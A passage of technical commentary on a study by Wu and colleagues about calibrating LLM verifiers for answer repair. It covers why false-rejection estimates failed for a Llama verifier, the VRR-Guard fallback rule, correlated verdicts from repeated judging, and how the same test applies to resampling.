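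### How calibration failed for Llama

The Llama verifier accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. The unlabelled method estimated a false-rejection rate of 0.077 when the true rate was 0.609. Its estimate from 120 answers had been 0.27, so more data made it worse.

Take an answer with 3 acceptances out of 8, about what a correct answer receives from this verifier. With the true rates, b stays at its initial 80% and the system submits. With the estimated false-rejection rate, b drops to about 0.2%, and the system repairs an answer that is probably correct, at a damage rate of 94%. (Wu and colleagues write that the error inflates b, but this appears to be a slip, because a higher b would have led to fewer repairs.)

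The interval test might not have caught this, since it relies on the same estimates, which gave the verifier a respectable discrimination (J) of 0.57. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring J directly on labelled answers before trusting the calibration. But a low J doesn't always mean that estimated rates will perform worse than true ones. On BFCL, J was only 0.07, yet VRR-Stop did about as well with either, because most decisions were far from the threshold.

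### VRR-Guard

The fallback uses no estimated rates. VRR-Guard keeps the initial answer unless a repaired version receives at least δ more acceptances, and it submits whichever answer it has at the end. With 8 verdicts and δ = 5, an answer with 4 or more acceptances cannot be replaced, because a repaired version would need at least 9.

If verdicts are independent, the chance that a wrong answer replaces a correct one in a given round is at most exp(−(M·J + δ)²/(2M)). For the Llama verifier, this bound is 18%, while an exact calculation gives 0.6%. In the experiment, VRR-Guard scored 79.3% and VRR-Stop scored 22.3%.

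Where repair was harmful, VRR-Guard scored at most two points below no repair, as expected from such a strict rule. In the normal setting, it missed half of the available gain. Wu and colleagues also chose δ = 5 by replaying these same seven settings, so the results may slightly overstate its performance. As written, the algorithm runs every permitted repair before submitting, so it uses a lot of compute even though it keeps most initial answers.

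### Repeated verdicts share mistakes

The belief update treats eight verdicts on one answer as independent evidence. With an FPR of 0.364, a majority of eight independent verdicts would accept a wrong answer 12% of the time. In the stress setting, a majority accepted 24% of the repairs that broke a correct answer. Either the verdicts share errors, as the LLM judges' verdicts did on MATH-500, or the verifier accepts wrong answers produced by repair more often than ordinary wrong answers.

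Even weak dependence can reverse a close decision. If verdicts on one answer have a correlation of 0.1, eight of them are equivalent to 4.7 independent verdicts under the earlier formula. When the evidence is scaled down accordingly, b for an answer with 4 acceptances out of 8 rises from 0.27 to 0.44, and the system should submit the answer instead of repairing it.

This may explain why VRR-Stop scored 2.8 points higher than the same rule did with the true rates. Its FPR estimate was 0.19 too low, and under the update formula, an estimate that low makes it submit answers with 4 acceptances. The low estimate seems to have offset another error, and a team can't count on that happening.

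Asking the same judge for more verdicts doesn't solve the problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends at least 10 to 20 verdicts per question when high confidence matters, but that number is meant to match the majority of 50 verdicts from the same judge, and that majority may be wrong.

### Applying the test to resampling

Independent resampling has no damage rate. If wrong answers and abstentions count the same, another draw after a rejection can't lower the expected score, so there is no need to test the sign of its expected value. If wrong answers count as worse than abstentions (a positive cost ratio), another draw can lower the expected score, and a team can put an interval around the draw's expected value and apply the same test.

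In the worked example with 12 acceptances among 50 wrong answers and a cost ratio of 1, the first attempt is worth between 0.39 and 0.50 across the FPR interval. The second is worth between −0.007 and +0.061, so the test supports one attempt but leaves the second undecided. Averaged over the possible FPRs, the second attempt gains 0.025 per task, and a team would lose that gain if it fell back to n = 1 whenever the test was undecided. The test ignores how much a team would lose by erring in each direction, so it works better as a warning that there is too little data than as a rule for choosing n.

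J is also a poor guide to the precision ceiling, because J is the difference between TPR and FPR, while the ceiling depends on their ratio. A strict verifier with a TPR of 0.10 and an FPR of 0.01 has a J of only 0.09, but at a solve rate of 30% its accepted answers are correct 81% of the time. A lenient verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.60 has a J of 0.35, but its precision at the same solve rate is 40%.

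The unlabelled calibration applies only to verifiers whose verdicts vary between runs on the same answer. Unit tests normally return the same result every time, so rerunning them provides no information about their FPR, and a team has to estimate it from labelled answers.
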